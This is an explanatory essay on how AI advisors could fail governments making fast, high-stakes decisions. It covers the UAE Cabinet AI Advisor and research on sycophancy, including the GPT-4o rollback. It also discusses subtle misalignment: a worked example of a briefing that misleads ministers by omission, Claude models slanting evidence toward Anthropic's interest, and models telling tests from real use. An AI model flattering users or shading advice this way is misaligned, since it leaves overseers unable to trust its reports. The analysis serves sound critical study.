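# How reliance on AI advisors can fail in fast, high-stakes collective decisions

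## AI advice for urgent public decisions: the practice and the case for it

An AI advisor is an AI system that recommends, ranks or analyses options for people who keep the formal power to decide. Governments have begun to use such systems for collective decisions, which are made by or for a group and bind it, such as those of a cabinet, a parliament or a military command. The United Arab Emirates approved an AI advisor for its Cabinet in September 2026. Supporters expect AI advice to make government quicker and better informed. Some also think governments will need it, because AI may soon change the world faster than ministries and legislatures can keep up. But officials who must decide quickly have little time to check whether the advice is good.

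### From a question to a signed decision

In a hypothetical case, hospitals in a foreign city report a cluster of unexplained pneumonia, and a cabinet has until the evening to decide whether to suspend flights from there. The health minister's staff ask an AI advisor for a recommendation. It uses the hospital reports and passenger records to estimate how many infected travellers may already have landed, and compares three options: leaving the flights alone, testing passengers on arrival, or suspending flights for two weeks. It ranks suspension first and gives its reasons and a cost estimate. This recommendation binds nobody, and the cabinet is free to reject it. The cabinet argues for an hour, the transport minister objects, and the prime minister signs an order that suspends the flights and binds airlines and passengers.

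The line between advising and deciding is sharp in law but blurs in practice, because the advisor also chose which three options to compare and which hospital reports to count. A cabinet with a week could ask for a second opinion or a fourth option, but ministers with only an hour mostly accept or reject what they are given. They still sign the decision, but the less time they have, the more of it the advice settles beforehand.

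### Why the time may get shorter

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. This is a reason to expect many more urgent public decisions. An intelligence explosion here means a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that decades of technical change happen in a few years.

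The argument depends mainly on AI research effort growing much faster than human research effort. Human research effort worldwide grows by roughly 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these trends mean that the number of AI "researchers" of fixed ability that the world can run grows about 25-fold a year. This growth barely affects total research effort while AI does only a small share of it, but once AI effort matches human effort, the total grows much faster too. The estimate leaves out any gain from models becoming more capable, which would raise it.

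These trends can't continue forever. According to the paper, the largest training runs can grow by roughly another 10,000-fold before they hit limits on electricity and other inputs. The step from research effort to actual technology is probably more doubtful. Researchers in mathematics or computer science can make a lot of progress through reasoning and simulation, but drug development and particle physics depend on slow or expensive experiments, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much less acceleration there. Even without the full century of progress, a speed-up of three or four times would strain governments that budget once a year and take several years to pass a major law.

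The two authors replay the years after 1925 at ten times the speed to show what the strain would be like. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Thirty former colonies become independent states, with written constitutions, within a year. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the government had had to decide within twenty-four hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

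Faster technological progress is a problem because people don't speed up with it. If everything sped up equally, history would run faster but come out the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the mismatch with a second thought experiment, in which technology advances at its historical pace from 1925 to 2025 but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Governments would be similarly short of time to settle matters such as the control of new weapons, the legal standing of digital minds and property claims in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such decisions to arrive in rapid succession and to be hard to reverse.

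### Piecemeal reform and what it needs

Governments often make mistakes, and they survive most of them because they can reverse them. Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, built a political theory on this in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He recommended "piecemeal social engineering", which means changing society in small steps whose results people can check and undo. His examples were modest, such as unemployment insurance, arbitration courts and school reform. He contrasted this approach with utopian planning, which redesigns a whole society from a single blueprint.

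Popper argues that nobody understands a society well enough to predict what a sweeping change will do to it, and that when a government changes many things at once, nobody can tell afterwards which change caused which result. He also makes a political argument. A leader carrying out a grand plan over many years has to press on despite complaints, and by silencing the unreasonable ones, the leader also silences people who could have reported that the plan was failing.

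Both points are about error correction: noticing that a decision was wrong, finding out why, and changing it while that is still possible. Each step takes time. Suppose a government changes its unemployment benefit and the effects take three years to show up in the statistics. In ordinary times, the labour market three years later is much like the one the reformers planned for, so they can compare the two and adjust the policy. During a tenfold acceleration, those three years would bring thirty years' worth of technical change. The jobs that recipients were expected to move into may have vanished, the statistics would mix the reform's effects with those of everything else, and restoring the old rules might help nobody.

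MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that trial and error would be too slow on the timescale of human institutions. One of their remedies is to build and test AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and decision-making advice now, so that officials already use them widely when the acceleration comes. An AI advisor could read incoming reports within minutes and flag any gap between them and what a policy's designers predicted, long before an annual review.

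They don't expect this to be enough, because human brains and institutional calendars would still hold decisions back even with superintelligent advisors. AI advice could shorten the time it takes to notice and diagnose a mistake, but reversing the mistake would still take a minister, a vote or a court. Much of the hope for AI advisors is also in tension with Popper. People hope the system will predict a mistake so that the government never makes it, but Popper wanted small trials because he distrusted forecasts of what large changes would do.

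### Shulman's pandemic

The researcher Carl Shulman makes the most detailed case for foresight of this kind in an interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Shulman goes through the COVID-19 pandemic from beginning to end and asks what trustworthy AI advisors, more capable than any human expert, would have changed.

The case for AI advice begins with spending on prevention years before the COVID-19 outbreak. Public health experts already knew that the influenza of 1918 had killed tens of millions of people, and that two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had recently broken out before health authorities contained them. Shulman puts the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion and concludes that spending as much as $100 billion a year on prevention would have been worth it. If a pandemic on that scale comes once a century, the expected loss is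 $100 billion a year, so the spending breaks even only if it prevents the pandemic for certain. If it merely halves the chance, such pandemics would have to come once every fifty years for the spending to break even. The figure is defensible, but it depends on how often one expects such pandemics and how well prevention works. At this stage, the AI advisor would mainly have added credibility with the people who write budgets, since experts already had most of this knowledge.

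With that money, Shulman argues, better sensors and surveillance networks would have identified the new virus sooner when the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan. But local officials may have held back bad news to avoid a panic that could hurt their careers. Shulman imagines AI advisors for both senior leaders and local officials. One system would read every local report and newspaper, then forecast for senior leaders how likely the outbreak was to escape control and how that would hurt them. Another would recommend to local officials what served the country as a whole, which would give those who followed it some protection from blame. Governments could then have stopped outgoing flights and traced contacts while containment was still possible.

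Hindsight makes this example look more favorable than it should. Most clusters of unexplained illness don't turn into pandemics, and an advisor sensitive enough to catch this one would presumably also raise false alarms. Whether it is worth closing airports in response to such warnings depends on how often they are false, and Shulman doesn't estimate that rate.

Shulman's example from testing is stronger. By his account, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) botched its own test for the virus and meanwhile prevented anyone else from testing, so local officials could barely trace contacts or track the epidemic. An AI advisor that the leadership trusted could have forecast the consequences of the delay, including its effect on the president's chances of re-election, and recommended overriding the agency. This would have taken little predictive skill, because the mistake was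 already visible and the harm from it grew daily. Officials could also have reversed the decision if the other tests had turned out worse. This example comes closest in Shulman's account to error correction as Popper understood it.

Shulman sees the largest sums at stake in vaccines. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for mass production before the vaccines had finished their trials, was big by historical standards, but he thinks spending ten times as much or more would have paid off. European governments haggled over prices and, by his estimate, lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. He thinks politicians are too cautious because they look foolish if they buy a useless vaccine but are seldom blamed for the extra deaths if they buy too little too late. He argues that they would be embarrassed to ignore an honest AI advisor if everybody could see what it recommended.

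An advisor could also have pressed for challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately expose vaccinated volunteers to the virus instead of waiting for them to catch it. Shulman thinks these would have brought vaccines months earlier. In his account, the advisor would predict delays, such as disputes over producing a suitable strain of the virus or a commission that breaks for the weekend when it could have decided three days sooner. It would also name the regulation to cancel or the official to replace. The advisor would go beyond summarising evidence for a minister and continually plan how to get a policy through the bureaucracy.

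### Wiblin's objections

Wiblin suggests to Shulman that a sceptic from outside the hard sciences would say some social questions may be unanswerable without experiments that nobody can run, however intelligent the system. Shulman answers that some people already forecast political and social events better than others, which could not happen if there were nothing to know. He says the view that vaccines could arrive far faster than ever before was more common among people who understood the details, while others relied too heavily on how slow past trials had been. He adds that humanity understands disease and the economy better than it did 200 years ago, and that AI would bring vastly more effort to the same questions.

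That reply shows that progress is possible, but not how far it extends. Good forecasters build their records on questions that resolve within months and resemble earlier ones, while an intelligence explosion would raise questions with few precedents. Much of Popper's doubt about large predictions still applies to those questions, and people would still learn things from small trials that they couldn't learn from any amount of analysis.

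Wiblin also asks why people would trust an AI advisor, even one with an excellent record, when they believe all sorts of nonsense. Shulman answers that only a few people in power need to trust it, and they could use systems that their own allies had built or audited. Leaders want popular results, so they have a motive to listen. AI would also give them enough competent and loyal staff to carry out a decision in every office below them, which they lack now. A president who wanted vaccines quickly but couldn't understand the technology would no longer depend on finding hundreds of trusted experts.

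This is plausible, but it depends on the auditing. Shulman accepts this elsewhere in the interview, where he doubts that anyone could simply take ChatGPT's word on how to regulate the company that made it. He says that people may need to do a lot of work on ways to test and verify AI advice, and that it is unclear how advanced the technology will be when the early decisions come up.

The hardest objection to answer seems to be that politics is a contest for power. Before the 2020 election, the Democrats had less reason than President Trump to want a vaccine by polling day, so they might have asked their own AI advisors how to delay it. Shulman replies that such sabotage benefits a party only when voters blame the wrong party for the damage, and that much of the public and the political elite would find it abhorrent if they could see it. Voters could also ask their own AI systems which party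 would leave them better off in four years. He thinks that if even 5% of them took the answers seriously and switched sides accordingly, the effect on politicians could be enormous.

On this argument, wider use of AI advice by voters would counter its misuse by parties. That may be right in the long run, and Shulman's best guess is that the technology will on balance greatly improve public understanding. It helps less in a crisis that lasts weeks, because voters can't hold leaders to account until the next election. His case is therefore strongest when leaders and the public want the same outcome and the mistake is already obvious, as with the CDC's test.

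### The Cabinet AI Advisor in the United Arab Emirates

At least one cabinet now has a real AI advisor, unlike the hypothetical ones Shulman describes. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the Cabinet and of the boards of federal bodies and government companies. *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (The National, 2025) gives the starting date as January 2026. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reports that on 2 September 2026 ministers approved a system called the Cabinet AI Advisor, which consists of 32 specialised AI assistants.

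According to the official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, the assistants assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the Cabinet, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and make recommendations drawn from an approved set of sources. The system is also meant to work with ministers around the clock, following up on decisions and how officials carry them out. The prime minister said the aim was "faster and more accurate decisions".

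The speed would come from assistants working in parallel. Sami Abdel Nour, an AI expert interviewed in 24.ae's *32 مساعداً للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم صناعة القرار الحكومي في الإمارات* (2026), said that one assistant could work on a new policy's cost to the budget while others examined its effects on the labour market, families and the environment. In the usual procedure, the file passes from one team to the next. Abdel Nour stressed that a human must still verify the inputs, weigh the political and ethical side, and answer for the final decision.

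Follow-up matters more for error correction than speed does. Mohammed Al Ketbi, one of several Emirati specialists in Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون* (2026), expects AI in government to help leaders decide and then track what happens afterwards, flagging delays, risks and when further action may be necessary. A cabinet that learned within a week that a policy was stalling would have part of what Popper asked for. Al Ketbi's colleague Sultan Al Raeesi added that the growing role of AI in policy needs clear rules on transparency, verification and accountability. Both belong to a national experts' programme and spoke nine days after the launch, when nobody could yet have tested their expectations.

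One item in the September announcement seems to go beyond pure advice. The Cabinet also approved a system for issuing its decisions "within a governed framework", with support from the Cabinet AI Advisor and from agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out a chain of tasks by itself towards a goal. The system is meant to provide continuity and speed up decisions, but the statement doesn't specify which steps ministers will still perform themselves. A federal decree-law has since set clearer limits. Al Amir (2026) reported in December, in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, that the law allows federal bodies to use AI in making decisions and allows AI systems to analyse and formulate recommendations, but forbids those systems to exercise discretionary powers. It also requires human oversight in proportion to the risk. On paper, then, people still make any decision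 that calls for judgement.

It is not yet known whether the advice has improved decisions. The government had said that its annual meetings in November would review its departments' progress in using AI. Emarat Al Youm's *«الوزاري للذكاء الاصطناعي والتنمية» يستعرض مستجدات تنفيذ المبادرات الحكومية* (2026) describes a session at those meetings of the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, which also uses the new system. Ministers reviewed the progress of AI and digital projects, along with energy, taxation and the labour market, but the report gives no results for the Cabinet AI Advisor. No public evaluation of the advisor seems to have appeared in the three months after its launch.

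That is a short time. Officials can measure one part of the stated aim, speed, almost at once by comparing the number of days from proposal to decision before and after the launch. Measuring the other part, accuracy, takes years, because someone has to record what the system predicted, wait for the policy to work or fail, and compare the two. The government could therefore truthfully report faster decisions long before anyone knew whether they were more accurate, and other governments might copy the system based on its speed alone.

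### Where the advice could go wrong

AI advice can fail in several ways. An advisor may favour the view that the minister already holds. Its advice may serve a goal slightly different from the cabinet's, or the interests of whoever controls the system. Officials may trust good advice too little and bad advice too much. If many governments consult the same few models, one error can affect all of them at once. When a decision goes badly, the official who signed it may blame the AI. Each of these failures would do limited damage if people noticed it while they could still reverse the decision. Supporters value the speed of AI advice because it lets governments correct mistakes sooner. It is harder to tell whether that speed also leads governments into new mistakes that nobody notices until it is too late to undo them.

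## Sycophancy: advice that agrees with the person asking

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy. An advisor isn't being sycophantic when it rejects a minister's plan in warm language, or when it endorses the plan because the evidence supports it. Sycophancy also differs from ordinary error because the advice depends on who is asking. An advisor that is wrong because it used out-of-date hospital figures, for example, would give the same wrong answer to a minister with the opposite view.

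One test for sycophancy is to ask the question twice with the same facts, changing only the opinion that the asker states. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) illustrates the result with two conversations about intermittent fasting. A user who has heard that it works is told that the evidence is encouraging, while a user who has read that it is a fad is told that the case for it looks weak. Each answer sounds reasonable by itself, so a user who saw only one would have no reason to suspect sycophancy. In the hypothetical cabinet that has until the evening to decide whether to suspend flights, staff could submit the same hospital reports twice, once for a minister who favours suspension and once for a minister who opposes it. If the ranking of the options changes, the advice has probably been influenced by the minister's opinion.

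An opinion can be evidence, which complicates the test. A health minister who suspects that the virus spreads before symptoms appear may know something the reports leave out, and an honest advisor should give that suspicion some weight. The advisor is sycophantic only if it shifts its answer more than the opinion warrants, which is hard to judge when the asker is an expert. The test works best when the asker states only a preference.

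In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy. They asked for comments on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, sometimes adding that the user really liked or really disliked the text. The comments became more positive or more negative to match. They also challenged correct answers by asking "Are you sure?", and one assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use variants of the same tests.

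### How training produces agreement

The usual explanation is that chatbots learn sycophancy from human raters. Developers first train a model to predict text from a large collection of documents, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Raters then compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict these choices, and adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. If raters tend to pick answers that agree with the user, the preference model will learn to score agreement highly, and the chatbot can learn to agree with users even if nobody intended it.

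Sharma and colleagues labelled 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features and found that a match with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, although no single feature changed the odds by much. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Optimising answers against the preference model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

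*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more sycophantic. This happens if, before this training, sycophantic answers are more common among the model's highest-scoring answers than among its answers overall. Suppose a fifth of a model's answers are sycophantic, but a third of its top-scoring answers are. Training towards the top scores then raises the overall share above a fifth, even if the raters had only a slight bias.

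More recent work suggests that raters are blamed too much for sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating than the rejected ones, often in cases where agreement was appropriate. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models at every stage of training. On each of three benchmarks, the models were at least 92% as sycophantic before preference training as after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Even when trained only to predict text, the models sided with the user about 72% of the time on a benchmark that offered a choice of two opinions.

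These models are far smaller than the ones a government would use, so the proportions may differ for larger systems. But the result puts more responsibility on developers, who choose the example answers, and makes a simple fix less likely. Removing obvious flattery from the preference data may not be enough either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model learned sycophancy from preference data with no blatant examples of it. In pairs where exactly one answer endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

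### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

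Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests, which did not measure sycophancy, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight and released the update. By Sunday the company could see the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

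OpenAI corrected this mistake fairly well, noticing it within days and restoring the old model. The flattery was conspicuous, and OpenAI had 500 million weekly users, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so some were bound to complain. A cabinet's advisor has a few dozen users, and they might enjoy the flattery. A government would also find it harder to reverse decisions it had made before anyone noticed the problem. If it judged the advisor by how satisfied ministers were, it would repeat OpenAI's mistake, because sycophancy satisfies users.

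### Yes-men

Organisations had this problem long before chatbots. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that when a firm evaluates workers by their superiors' subjective judgments, the workers have a reason to conform to their superiors' opinions. The firm is only trying to reward effort, and the incentive to conform is a side effect.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the basic model. A boss has a rough idea of some number, such as how many infected travellers have landed, and an employee can work out a better estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the employee's estimate only by how close it is to the boss's own. An employee who doesn't know the boss's figure does best by working hard and reporting honestly, because the most accurate estimate is also the best guess at what the boss believes. But suppose the employee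 hears that the boss thinks the number is 400, while passenger records suggest 900. Reporting 900 would make the employee look incompetent, so the employee reports 400 and the boss learns nothing.

Raters who can't check an answer have to compare it with what they already believe, as a boss might when judging an employee's advice. In experiments by Sharma and colleagues, crowd workers without internet access became less reliable at choosing the truthful answer as the misconceptions got harder. Training reinforces whatever raters reward, so a chatbot can learn to agree with people even though it has no promotion to seek.

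In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins find that employees competing for promotion become yes-men when their supervisor's initial opinion is strong and little information arrives afterwards. Both conditions hold when a confident leader has a few hours to decide.

In the basic model, the boss's remedy is to hide their own estimate until the employee has reported. This should be easier with a chatbot than with staff, because staff know what the minister said in last week's speech and a new chatbot session starts without that knowledge. The advantage shrinks if the system works with the same ministers around the clock, as the Emirati Cabinet's advisor is meant to do, or if it remembers earlier conversations. OpenAI found that such memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Ministers also may not want to hide their opinions. *Why Yes Men* notes that real bosses with yes-men usually make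 their views plain, perhaps because their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree. A minister who has already announced a policy could want the AI's agreement for a similar reason.

Cheng and Reshidi show that sycophancy can also arise when nobody rewards agreement. In their model, a company wants its AI to look as reliable on the user's topic as its advertising suggests, although the AI is actually less reliable on that topic. If the user expects the answer to be 400 and the AI's honest estimate is 700, an answer of 550 is sycophantic and an answer of 850 is an exaggeration. If users check all answers at the same rate, the company often has a reason to exaggerate, because answers far from what users expect make the system look precise. When users mostly check surprising answers, the company has a reason to keep answers close to 400, where they are less likely to be checked.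 Officials probably also check mostly the answers that surprise them, which may be rational. Cheng and Reshidi mention the case of a user who is blamed for an error only if the advice led to a departure from the status quo. The result is theoretical and assumes that the company tunes its model deliberately, but it means that better raters alone might not solve the problem.

Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues that sycophancy is worst in government, because a firm that runs on flattery loses money and may go bankrupt, while a government gets little or no such feedback. He has a point about governments, since voters react slowly. But companies that sell AI advice may not lose money by flattering their customers either, because the customers seem to like it.

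### What sycophantic advice does to people

The main evidence that AI models tend to agree with the person asking comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues, who published *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* in *Science* in March 2026. They gave 11 models thousands of personal questions and statements and found that the models affirmed what users had done, or proposed to do, 49% more often than humans did. In a set of 2,000 online forum posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time. The Decoder describes one of these cases, in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

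The team then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a sycophantic reply or a critical one. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Compared with those who talked to the critical version, those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it.

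Participants trusted the advice less when the researchers told them it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Many described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair". Sycophantic advice may therefore sway officials even when they know it comes from an AI.

Findings about quarrels between friends may not apply to cabinet decisions, because ministers have staff, opponents and official statistics, and somebody in the room usually disagrees. The experiments also compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from flattery and how much from criticism. Still, a minister defending a policy has a stake in having been right, as does someone defending their behaviour in a quarrel.

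### Current models

Sycophancy seems to be falling in at least some commercial models. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's testing, Anthropic reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6. "Wet blanket" replies, which are needlessly discouraging or preachy, became slightly more common. According to the card, the model can also largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far, but this ability is a reason for caution about any test result.

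Smaller open models do worse. In the November 2026 tests by Yang and colleagues, the finished versions of the three models sided with the user's stated opinion on 92% to 94% of questions about politics, philosophy and AI research. When a user pushed back on correct answers about mathematics or medicine, the models switched to a wrong answer 43% to 68% of the time. Results vary widely between models. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which models from seven families agreed with a user who simply stated a wrong belief 64% of the time on average, with a range from 47% to 95%.

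*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of one popular benchmark, notes that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user's input is a question instead of an assertion. It also cites the concern that the automated judges scoring these tests have often not been validated against human opinion. Sycophancy scores are more useful for comparing models on the same test than for predicting how often a minister will get a flattering answer.

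Cheng and Reshidi also cite a 2026 finding by Çelebi and colleagues that models adopt a self-described expert's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. Cabinet business is more like international law than elementary mathematics. None of these studies tested an advisor that a government uses, so nobody knows how sycophantic those systems are.

### What a yes is worth

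This example shows what a leader loses when an advisor simply agrees. Suppose a leader is 60% sure that a plan is right, and an honest advisor approves it. The advisor gives the correct verdict 85% of the time, whether the plan is right or wrong. Among 100 such plans, 60 would be right, and the advisor would approve 51 of those and 6 of the 40 wrong ones. So 51 of the 57 approved plans are right, and the leader should now be 89% sure.

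If 60 of a leader's 100 plans are right, a sycophantic advisor that approves 95% of right plans and 70% of wrong ones will approve 57 right plans and 28 wrong ones. Its approval should therefore raise the leader's confidence in a plan only from 60% to 67%.

| Among 100 plans, 60 right and 40 wrong | Honest advisor | Sycophantic advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Right plans approved | 51 | 57 |
| Wrong plans approved | 6 | 28 |
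| Chance that an approved plan is right | 89% | 67% |
| Wrong plans rejected | 34 | 12 |
| Chance that a rejected plan is right | 21% | 20% |

A plan approved by the sycophant has a 67% chance of being right, compared with 89% for one approved by the honest advisor. Because both give their approval in the same words, a leader who takes the sycophant for an honest advisor will be too confident in the plan, and may skip the second opinion or small trial that would have exposed a bad one.

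An objection from either advisor lowers the chance that the plan is right to about 20%, so the sycophant's objections are still worth hearing. But the sycophant objects to only 12 of the 40 wrong plans, while the honest advisor objects to 34. An advisor that objects to everything is no improvement, because its objections don't help tell right plans from wrong ones. The increase in "wet blanket" replies therefore matters, even though it is small.

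### Rival factions

Sycophancy could do more damage in a group, because people who disagree can each receive support. Suppose a second faction in the cabinet is 60% sure that the plan is wrong, and consults its own sycophantic advisor, which leans towards that faction just as strongly. If the two advisors err independently, then about two times in three both factions will hear that they are right. When that happens, if each faction assumes its advisor is honest, one becomes 89% sure that the plan is right and the other 89% sure that it is wrong. The gap between their estimates of the chance that the plan is right grows from 20 percentage points to 79.

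With one honest advisor, both factions would hear the same verdict. If it were yes, the supporters would move to 89% and the opponents from 40% to 79%, so the gap would shrink to about 10 points. The factions could also limit the damage by comparing the advice they received, since two confident, contradictory answers would mean that at least one advisor was unreliable, but rivals making a quick decision may not bother.

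The evidence on whether this happens is mixed. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations with sycophantic models made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. But Cheng and Reshidi report a 2026 study by Conlon and Schwardmann, which found that AI advice made people's choices less polarised on average even though the advice was measurably sycophantic. Both findings can be true, because sycophantic advice can still be more moderate than the view of the person asking. Suppose one faction wants to spend nothing on border testing, the other wants to spend $100 million, and the evidence supports $50 million. Sycophantic advisors might recommend $30 million to the first and $70 million to the second, and factions that followed this advice would end up closer together than they started. Positions seem most likely to harden when the choice is yes or no,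 as with the flights, because there is no middle figure to move towards.

### Accepting the question as asked

An advisor can also please a leader by answering the question exactly as the leader put it. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Similarly, a detailed analysis of whether to suspend flights tonight or tomorrow will seem to confirm that suspending them is right.

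*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (April 2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, looked at how chatbots handle this. One person spent a couple of days writing four scenarios, putting them to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and comparing the answers with the advice a good advisor should give. In one scenario, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after its safety team finds worrying but inconclusive signs of deception in a new model. In another, an executive about to enter a meeting asks how to divide computing power between teams. The other two involve a Senate aide choosing which health bills to prioritise and a product manager who wants a new career.

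In the high-stakes cases, the chatbots mostly went straight into detailed analysis. They rarely asked whether the user should be deciding alone or so quickly, and rarely mentioned the biases that anyone in that position would have. A couple mentioned the public importance of a pandemic preparedness bill with little political appeal, but only in passing. The conclusions are very tentative, as the author says. The note has no scoring system or independent judge, and developers have since released newer models. It is best read as a description of a pattern worth measuring properly.

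The note also offers draft guidance that a developer could add to the written principles it trains a model to follow. Under this guidance, an advisor should point out when a decision is unusually consequential, ask whether the process matches the stakes, and suggest options beyond the two on offer. It should raise neglected ethical considerations openly, for example by saying that the point is separate from the question. It should disagree directly and briefly, and more readily when the stakes are high. It should then normally help anyway, because the decision belongs to the user. In a sample conversation, the executive dismisses the safety researchers' worries as science fiction and wants help presenting a minimal allocation for them. The model states its disagreement on one point and then helps.

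This guidance seems mostly sensible, and a cabinet could give its own advisor similar instructions without waiting for a developer. But it also tells the advisor not to question the framing if the user would find that frustrating, and to hold back considerations that might seem preachy or irrelevant, which works against the rest of the guidance. Forethought wants to avoid an advisor so tiresome that people stop using it, which is a real risk. However, leaders who are hurried and sure of themselves are the most likely to find a challenge frustrating, and they also need it most. The draft partly deals with this by asking whether the user would be thankful "either now or in hindsight". To apply that standard, the advisor has to predict how the leader will feel once the outcome is known, but its training has mostly rewarded it for how people feel immediately.

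## Subtle misalignment: advice that serves a slightly different goal

Subtle misalignment is a small, hard-to-see difference between the goal an advisor's recommendations serve and the goal of the people it advises. Suppose the cabinet deciding on flights wants to keep deaths low without ruining the tourist season, and its AI advisor gives deaths slightly more weight than the ministers do. Most of the time the two goals lead to the same recommendation. But when the choice is close, the advisor will recommend suspending flights when the ministers, with the same information, would have chosen to test passengers.

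A subtly misaligned advisor leans towards suspension whoever asks, unlike a sycophantic one. An incompetent advisor serves the cabinet's goal but gets the answer wrong, for example by misreading the passenger records, and better data would help. A captured advisor serves another party, such as an airline or the company that runs the system. Subtle misalignment may benefit nobody, because it can be an unintended by-product of training.

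Ministers can rarely tell from a single decision which of these failures occurred, since all of them may produce the same wrong recommendation. The difference matters when choosing a fix. A more capable model will usually be less incompetent, but if its goal is slightly off, greater capability only makes its case more persuasive.

### A briefing with no false sentence

An advisor that leans towards suspension could mislead the cabinet without stating anything untrue. Suppose hospitals have reported 40 cases, and half the patients work at the same poultry plant, which suggests they caught the illness from birds rather than from each other. The briefing leaves out the plant. It opens with the three deaths and mentions only on page four that all three patients already had serious lung disease. It compares doing nothing, testing on arrival and a two-week suspension, but omits a three-day suspension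 that would last until the laboratory results arrive. It says testing could miss 10% to 60% of infected travellers, but gives the cost of suspension as a flat $30 million, although that figure is just as uncertain.

Every sentence would survive a fact-check, and ministers with only an evening to decide probably wouldn't hear about the poultry plant from anyone else.

Economists have studied advisors of this kind for decades. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two main families of models, one in which advisors can withhold information but not lie, and another in which they can lie freely. The cabinet can partly counter withholding by treating the advisor's silence as a warning and asking, for instance, whether the patients had anything in common. But to do this, ministers have to know which way the advisor leans and guess what sort of fact might be missing.

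Current models do slant which evidence they choose and how they describe it. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for research papers to help decide whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid but duller one. All the Claude models tested described the research as more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic, Claude's developer, than when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Most of the models never mentioned a possible bias, though Claude Fable 5 often noted a conflict of interest when the offer came from Anthropic.

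### What a biased advisor can still communicate

An adviser's bias makes advice less informative even when the listener knows about it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed this in *Strategic Information Transmission*, using a model in which a better-informed sender advises a receiver, who then acts. The sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies.

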